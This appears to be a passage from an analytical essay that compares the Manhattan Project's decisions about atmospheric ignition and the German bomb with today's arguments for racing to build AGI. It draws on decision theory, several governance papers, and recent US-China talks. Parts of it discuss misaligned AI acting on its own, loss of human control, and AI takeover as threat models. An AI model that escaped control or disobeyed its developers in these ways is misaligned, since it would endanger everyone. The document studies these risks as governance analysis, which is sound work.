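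Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, never fell below about 1.6, and the fire goes out at any ratio above 1. Reaching such temperatures would also have required a far larger bomb than any then planned. The report still recommends further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. According to Wiescher and Langanke, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions in the early 1950s and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed.

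Bethe was right about the physics, but Oppenheimer and Compton also needed to know how likely he was to be wrong. Good physicists make mistakes about bombs. In 1954, the American Castle Bravo test released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. A similar error in the ignition calculation would have mattered only if it was larger than the safety margin. A bound based on exaggerated dangers is therefore much more reassuring than a low best guess.

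### Maximin in 1939, 1942 and 1944

The decision turned on whether an atomic explosion would ignite the air and whether Germany would build a bomb. Together these give four states.

| Option | Air ignites, Germany builds | Air ignites, Germany doesn't build | Air doesn't ignite, Germany builds | Air doesn't ignite, Germany doesn't build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Extinction | Extinction | Both sides have the bomb | Only the Allies have it |
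| Don't build | Extinction | Nobody has the bomb | Only Germany has it | Nobody has the bomb |

In 1939 ignition played no part in the decision, so only the last two columns mattered. The worst outcome of building the bomb was a war in which both sides had it, and the worst outcome of not building it was that only Hitler had it. Anyone who thought that two armed sides would deter each other could use maximin to argue for building, and Frisch and Peierls made roughly this argument.

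The first two columns come from Teller's question in July 1942. With them included, maximin gives a tie, because if an Allied bomb would have ignited the atmosphere, so would a German one. The first column matches S3, with a German test in place of a rival's AI. Compton's remark overlooks that Germany could not have used a bomb to enslave anybody in a world where bombs ignite the atmosphere. His conclusion follows only if we set aside the state in which both options end in extinction, as the protective criterion does, and compare the rest. Building can then still end in extinction, while the worst result of not building is Nazi rule, so the Allies should not build.

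In theory, the Allies could also have escaped the first column by publishing the calculation, since Germany would have had the same reason to avoid the danger if it had been real. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star, although Nautilus says this was not why Germany gave up on the bomb. Bethe's calculations removed both ignition columns, so the choice was again what it had been in 1939.

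The Alsos Mission, described in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Michael Joseloff’s Interview*, was an Allied operation to find out how far the German project had got. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. If that rules out the third column, only the last one is left, and the original case for building disappears. But maximin lets the developer drop a state only when it is no longer possible, so someone who thought Germany might still be hiding a laboratory would have had to keep building until the German surrender in May 1945.

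Invented scores can illustrate the value of knowing earlier whether Germany would build a bomb. Suppose a German monopoly scores 0, two arsenals 60, an Allied monopoly 90 and no bomb 100, and g is the probability that Germany builds one. Building then scores 90 − 30g on average and not building scores 100 − 100g, so building is better when g is above 1/7, or about 14%. Above that level, knowing in advance what Germany will do is worth 10 × (1 − g) points, because the Allies can avoid building a bomb they don't need. That is 5 points when g is 50% and 8 points when g is 20%.

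As with the redwood forest, this information has no value under maximin. Finding out first whether Germany is building a bomb, and building one only if it is, has a worst score of 60, the same as building regardless. If finding out takes so long that Germany gets ahead, the worst score falls to 0 and maximin rules out investigating first. Such a delay was a serious worry in 1939 because a bomb would take years to make. The sensible plan was to start building, investigate at the same time, and stop if there turned out to be no German threat.

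Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, followed that plan. In 1939 he convinced himself that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its effort to build a bomb, he left the project, the only scientist to do so for that reason, and agreed not to tell his colleagues why. He later recalled that when he asked others why they stayed, many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

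The project had begun as insurance against Hitler, but most of the people working on it continued after that danger passed. Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, but it was a new one. Someone with that aim would rank an Allied monopoly above a world without the bomb, which would reverse the last column of the table.

### Whether the race was a mistake

Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter was the one great mistake of his life, though he added that the danger from Germany was some justification. Szilard's regrets were more about how the bomb was used. In July 1945 he and 69 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan before offering public terms of surrender. The petition, which never reached Truman,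 also warned that rival powers might one day be able to destroy each other's cities without notice.

People who consider the race a mistake can argue that it brought nuclear weapons forward. Without the fear of Hitler, the United States might have spent far less on the bomb, and the first one might have come years later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control would have had better prospects. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, helped by secrets its spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. The race also didn't prevent a German bomb, because Germany wasn't building one.

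The same thing happened in the late 1950s. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1961, and the United States rushed to catch up. A 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about 40 American missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, wrote that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on an illusory threat. There had been a similar scare over Soviet bombers a few years earlier. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about the United States in the 1970s, when it built up an enormous biological weapons programme partly because it assumed that the United States was secretly continuing its own, which President Nixon had shut down.

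Anyone who looks for false alarms will find some, so these cases do not show how often fears of a rival are false. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build its first atomic bomb, but it took four years.

The other reading is that the scientists were right on the evidence they had. German physicists had discovered fission, Germany had a research programme and some of the best people in the field, and its government was conquering Europe. By the scores above, even a one-in-seven chance of a German bomb would justify building one first, and in 1940 hardly anyone could have confidently estimated a lower chance. On this view, the decision Einstein came to regret was sound but unlucky.

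This seems right about the decision to start, but it does not cover what happened later. The United States set up the Alsos Mission only in the autumn of 1943, when the bomb project was already enormous. A country that joins a race because it fears a rival ought to spend heavily on finding out what the rival is doing. The evidence of 1940 also cannot justify carrying on in December 1944. Those who stayed needed a different argument, and Rotblat's recollections suggest that some of them did not have one.

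### The argument for racing to AGI

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the modern argument for racing, then argues against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of thinking. The argument for racing assumes that developers can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who does, and that another country is racing or probably will. An authoritarian state that won could make its rule worldwide and permanent. If all of this is true, a country that holds back risks letting a dangerous rival get AGI first, as the Allies feared in 1939 that Germany would get the atomic bomb first.

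Supporters can add that AGI would bring cures and prosperity sooner. They can also say that slowing down may do little for safety, because researchers learn most about aligning powerful systems by studying them, and may soon get those systems to do much of the research. Finally, if AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become decisive. These are good reasons to take the argument seriously, but whether the wartime case supports it depends on how similar the two races are.

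### Whether the builder's own product is the danger

For a few weeks in 1942, the Manhattan Project scientists thought their own bomb might destroy the world without anybody intending it. Misaligned AI is the same kind of danger. LA-602 exaggerated every uncertain quantity and still found a safety factor above 1 against igniting the atmosphere, but nobody has been able to do the same for AI. If developers made the most dangerous plausible assumption about everything they don't understand in their systems, the result would not be reassuring. Applied to AI, the condition in Compton's memoir would therefore mean not building yet.

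A bomb that does not ignite the atmosphere also does nothing more until someone uses it, whereas an AI can act by itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the military advantage expected from superintelligence, which is the usual reason for racing, makes this danger worse. If superintelligence can defeat the armed forces of a great power, losing control of it would be a disaster for the country that built it. It can provide that advantage only if it improves too quickly for rivals to respond, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.

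Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point about safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Testing also loses much of its value if the developer can't stop without falling behind. Supporters of racing can reply that AI systems may speed up safety research too. But that requires the developer to use them for safety research, and in a race it has a strong incentive to have them improve its next model instead.

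Katzke and Futerman quote Compton's remark and call it an extreme position. They imagine a United States that expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China builds one, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considered those two outcomes equally bad would build. But if China also had a 10% chance of losing control of the superintelligence it built, holding back would carry a 2% chance of a loss of control and an 18% chance of domination. Building would then be the worse choice if losing control were more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. Someone could think human extinction is that much worse than domination without going as far as Compton.

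### Whether the rival is racing

In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers published the weights of many leading models for anyone to download. That may change, and the missile gap is a reminder to check regularly whether such judgements overstate or understate a race.

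Detecting a rival's superintelligence project may be easier than detecting a German bomb project was in 1942. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need data centres so large that other countries could see them being built, although they accept that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. Observers can also watch government spending and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. They could learn what a rival has built without learning what it intends, but for most of the war the Allies knew neither about Germany.

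Another difference is that Germany made its decision in 1942 knowing little about the Allied project, whereas a country that announces a race to AGI gives its rivals a reason to join in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among their reasons against racing, and it can change which choice is better under their own payoffs. After several adjustments, they give each side 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, whatever the rival does. But if racing makes the rival certain to race, it yields only 1 point, and holding back does better on average if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than one in three.

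Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race are so great that mutual restraint is clearly best for both sides. They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other side 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back earns 10p on average and racing earns 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a country would not need to trust its rival very much. If a lone racer got 9.5 points instead of 2, the country would need to be about 67% sure that its rival would hold back. Supporters of racing think that winning is worth a great deal, so they should dispute the payoff for racing alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

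Maximin would favour racing under both sets of payoffs, because the side that holds back alone gets the lowest score. It gives no weight to the possibility that both sides get 10 points. However, the single point for a mutual race is an average that includes some chance of extinction, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, and the table lists extinction as a separate outcome, racing has the worse worst case unless the rival would build the same dangerous system anyway. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever it does, because they think no real country is in that situation, though many supporters of racing believe their own country is.

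### Whether winning ends the risk

The United States won the race for the bomb and kept its monopoly for four years. It did not use that time to prevent anyone else from getting the bomb, and a much longer arms race followed. Supporters of racing to build AI expect an AI lead to be different because it could grow and the winner could use it to stop everyone else.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the lead would be large enough. An AI that could overwhelm today's armed forces may not overwhelm a rival whose AI is only slightly less advanced, and spies can probably steal a model much as the Soviet Union stole the design of the bomb. Winning the race also would not end the danger, because a later, more powerful AGI might not obey its developers even if the first one did, or the wrong people might gain control of an AGI years afterwards.

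The leader can also win the AI race only if its rivals don't stop it by force. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres first, with cyberweapons or missiles, and hope that the war stayed limited. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. The Manhattan Project never faced this problem, because the Allies were already at war with Germany and the Germans had no idea how close the Allies were to building a bomb.

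Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of such a war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the country would have no need to hurry. The country might keep its progress secret, which would be hard with a project this large. Or its rivals might think they have a good chance of winning, but they will think so only if the race is close, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

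## Limited pauses, speed limits and verified halts

Instead of racing or stopping outright, a developer that is ahead can pause for only as long as its lead lasts, keep building under a speed limit, or work for a halt that also binds its rivals. Adding these options to the example table could change how minimax regret ranks Race against Pause, but it matters more whether any of them has a better worst case.

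With a limited pause, the developer in S3 would resume just before the rival caught up, so the rival would never get ahead. If the extra months were enough to solve alignment, everyone would survive. If they weren't, the developer's own system would take over, so the option's worst outcome is still 0. Maximin therefore ranks it equal to Race and Pause, even if it makes catastrophe much less likely. Economists who study such options still look for worst cases, but they look at how badly safety research might work or what a company might hide from its regulator, for example, rather than at final outcomes.

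### A ceiling on danger and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers a regulator who wants to make two promises. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe, roughly the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. The second is a deadline requiring each stage of development to arrive no more than a set number of months later than it would at full speed. This allowed delay represents how far behind a rival is, since a developer delayed any longer could lose its lead. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, so it corresponds to a takeover.

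Both promises depend on what Gan calls the productivity of safety research, which is how much protection a month of it provides. Nobody has measured this productivity, and the regulator must choose a rule before learning it. A promise is therefore a guarantee only if it holds at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out.

The developer divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard at any moment is

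[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is how capable the best system is, h(F) is the monthly danger of operating it, k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months and adds months of operating dangerous systems, so it usually helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime.

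Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, developers need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If the leader halted, the rival would need about 12 months to catch up. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times that, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the productivity that fits the project's judgements, a developer that used all its computing power for safety would need about 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in all. It has 30 months, made up of the 18 months of full-speed development and the 12 months the rival needs to catch up.

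No policy can keep both promises if productivity, as a fraction of the fitted value, is below

ln(h / c) / [v × (T + L)],

where h is the final system's unprotected operating hazard, c is the ceiling, v is the fastest monthly growth in safety knowledge at the fitted productivity, T is the time development takes at full speed, and L is the lead. In the scenario this is 4.05 / (0.236 × 30), or about 0.57. A regulator who thinks safety research might achieve nothing cannot guarantee any ceiling below the unprotected hazard.

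Gan also describes a policy that works from 0.69 upwards. The developer spends its whole 12-month lead on safety research and then follows its original schedule a year late. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, it can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

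At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe over the whole period. The 75% chance at full speed assumes the higher, fitted productivity, so the true gap between the two policies is larger. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, another version of the policy would reduce that loss to only 4.1%, also with an 8% risk.

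That is a large reduction in risk for a modest sacrifice, but it comes from this particular policy, not from the ceiling. A developer could stay under the ceiling for all 30 months and still run a total risk of up to 77%. A badly designed rule can even increase the risk. In one case, Gan assumes that safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value and adjusts the dangers so that full speed still carries a 75% risk. A rule that simply slows development to stay under the ceiling then delays it by up to 52 months and adds 20 percentage points to the risk.

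Gan does not model the rival's behavior, so the rival never speeds up in response, and the 8% excludes the chance that it builds unsafe AI. Gan also assumes that the developer obeys, that somebody can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once the final system is finished.

### Speed limits for a company that knows more than its regulator

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, drop the assumption that the developer shares the regulator's aims. In their model, a company learns about a technology's dangers by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

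The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology by each date if it were in control and had only its own evidence. It then forbids the company to go further, and adjusts the limit as new evidence arrives.

Suppose society would gain 1 from the next step if the technology is safe and lose 10 if it is dangerous. Ignoring what waiting might reveal, the regulator should allow the step if the chance of danger is below 1/11, or about 9%. A company that would gain the same 1 but bear only a tenth of the harm would go ahead at any chance below 50%. If the regulator's evidence suggests a 5% chance, it permits the step, and the company goes ahead unless its private tests put the chance above 50%, in which case the regulator would also want it to stop. On average, society therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had been in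 control, and sometimes better because of the company's extra knowledge.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including a tax, gives a better guarantee than the adaptive speed limit. If the technology has a finite number of levels, it is also the only policy that gives this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

The worst case here covers everything the company might privately learn and every degree of recklessness of this kind, but not how dangerous the technology is. The regulator and the company start from the same probability of danger, and the regulator's payoffs are averages. If they start at a 5% probability and AI turns out to be dangerous, an optimal speed limit can still let the company cause a catastrophe. The result is useful to a government that distrusts its AI companies, but offers little to someone who turned to maximin because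 nobody knows the probabilities. The result also leaves out rivals, who would not be subject to the limit.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom does not look for a guarantee at all. He compares how many more years people alive today could expect to live. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If aligned superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, launching gives more expected years than never launching when

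(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds if x is below about 97%. The threshold is so high because extinction costs the average person 40 years in this calculation, while never building superintelligence costs 1,360. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. For any one person, maximin gives a tie, since they could die tomorrow whatever anyone does about AI.

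Waiting can be better than launching at once, even when the risk is below the threshold. Bostrom's formula puts the best launch time at about 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20% and safety research halves it every year. The risk would by then be 3.4%. In a more detailed version, progress on safety is fastest just after developers have a system ready to deploy, because researchers can then study it directly. They make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, and then slow down. Bostrom therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, typically for months or a few years.

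Gan's scenario seems to support the opposite timing, since a 12-month pause there reduces the risk most at the very start, from 75% to 15%. Pausing later is clearly better only if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early lessons lose their value as systems change. But the scenario begins when AI can already automate software engineering, so even a pause at the start would come late by today's standards.

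Bostrom adds that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, because a real pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, lifting it could bring a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI.

Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this choice a "deniability clause". If critics call the conclusion reckless, he says, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies. Häggström finds the choice especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

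The charge of evasion seems unfair, since Bostrom puts "existing people" in his title and explains what he leaves out. But limiting the analysis to existing people strongly affects the result. Bostrom notes that, in theory, even very long delays can be best for someone who counts future people, if the delays reduce existential risk.

Häggström's second objection applies even if only living people count. He doubts that most of them would accept a substantial risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000, and many, like him, care about future generations. Bostrom allows for people who value each extra year less than the last, which makes him more cautious but doesn't change the overall pattern. But an average of life-years leaves out much of what people want, so they would not agree to the 97% risk.

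Finally, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence, since requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. This is a reasonable demand to make of a developer, but it cannot help in S3, where the rival has not sought consent either.

### An agreement that stops the rival too

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), MIRI's technical governance team proposed a way to stop the rival. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, they expect someone else would catch up, probably in a couple of years. Their agreement therefore starts with those two countries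 but aims to include every other one.

It limits the total number of computing operations that developers may use to train a system. Training with more than 10^24 operations is illegal, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 requires approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could build safe systems for specific purposes such as driving.

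Enforcement depends on chips because the most advanced systems need thousands of specialised ones. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and informants, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The United States and China could each check the other's compliance independently. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and members could go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

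The agreement also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues regret but consider necessary. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. If this continued for four years after the halt began, a system trained just under the limit would match one that had needed 81 times as much computation at the start. Governments would then have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary home computers. Under the agreement, governments would check for forbidden research by interviewing the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills and by protecting whistleblowers.

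If all this worked, the agreement would prevent the rival's takeover in S3, but like any verified halt, it would not prevent the pandemic in S4.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might fail, for example because of a country outside it or a secret state project inside it. A new method that needed far less computation could make counting chips useless. In any of these cases, whoever was most willing to ignore the danger could still cause the takeover in S3. Leaders who suspected a secret project might then have to choose between pausing and racing again, either tolerating that risk or leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

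The agreement also leaves existing chips intact, so a country that openly quit could resume quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay that country by a decade or more, but the world would lose its safe uses of AI. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version partly because governments are more likely to accept it.

Even one possible secret project restores the tie under maximin. But a takeover seems less likely with the agreement than without it, because a secret project would have fewer chips and researchers than an open race. That would be less clear if the agreement stopped only the developers who were already cautious.

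### The talks and the American lead

Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. The American and Chinese governments have since at least begun to talk about the subject. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

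Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how that would work.

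These steps resemble the early stages of MIRI's plan, which begins with transparency and building confidence. None of these steps limits what anyone may train. For now, a developer or government that wants to slow down has to base its plans on how far ahead of its competitors it is.

Estimates of that lead vary. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and American efforts to stop Chinese companies copying US models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. These figures can all be right, since a small difference in test scores may take months to close.

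In Gan's scenario, a few months of lead make a large difference. If the lead is nine months instead of 12 and the ceiling stays the same, no policy can keep both promises when the productivity of safety research might be below about 64% of the fitted value. That threshold rises to 72% with a six-month lead and 78% with a four-month lead.

However, a leader that pauses may not be caught as soon as its present lead suggests. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and would continue. The rest depends on the United States, for instance through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies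 stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have no better models to copy. This may be why the AI Futures Project expects a rival four to eight months behind to need about a year to catch up with a leader that halted. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a great deal and is relatively easy to prevent. American companies that made their models harder to copy could therefore pause for longer, even without an agreement with China.
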